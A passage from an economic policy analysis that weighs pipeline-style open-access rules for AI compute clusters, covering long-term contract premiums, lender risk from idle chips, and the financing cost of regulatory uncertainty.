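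Under pipeline regulation, by contrast, customers with long contracts tend to pay more than short-term customers. On Pony Express, they paid one cent a barrel more in return for guaranteed space, and Barr reads FERC's decisions as requiring a premium of this kind. If a cluster owner could charge short-term customers no more than the anchor lab pays, the open chips would earn $5 or less, and the owner would miss out on that $394 million. Start-ups would pay less, but many more of them would queue for the chips.

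Lenders would worry most about a glut, when the open chips might find no customers. If they counted no income from those chips, the anchor lab would have to pay about $5.56 per chip-hour instead of $5 to guarantee the same total. Some labs would accept the higher price, but others might build their own clusters and, like Meta, escape the duty.

Barr warns that limits on guaranteed space could slow pipeline projects or make them smaller. He has represented pipeline companies, but his concern is reasonable. But the developers of Pony Express proposed the 10% share themselves, so they evidently thought they could still finance the project. Clusters are riskier, though, because a chip that sits idle for two years loses much of its useful life, while a pipeline with empty space in its first two years has decades to make up the lost income.

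Regulators could also copy the FCC's approach to the AT&T cable and leave dedicated clusters private unless an owner gained market power. New labs would get no immediate help, and lenders might charge more because the rules could change during a loan. An extra percentage point of interest on a five-year loan would add about four cents an hour to the cost of financing a $55,000 chip. That is roughly $37 million a year for the whole cluster, less than 1% of the $4.4 billion it would earn at $5 per chip-hour.
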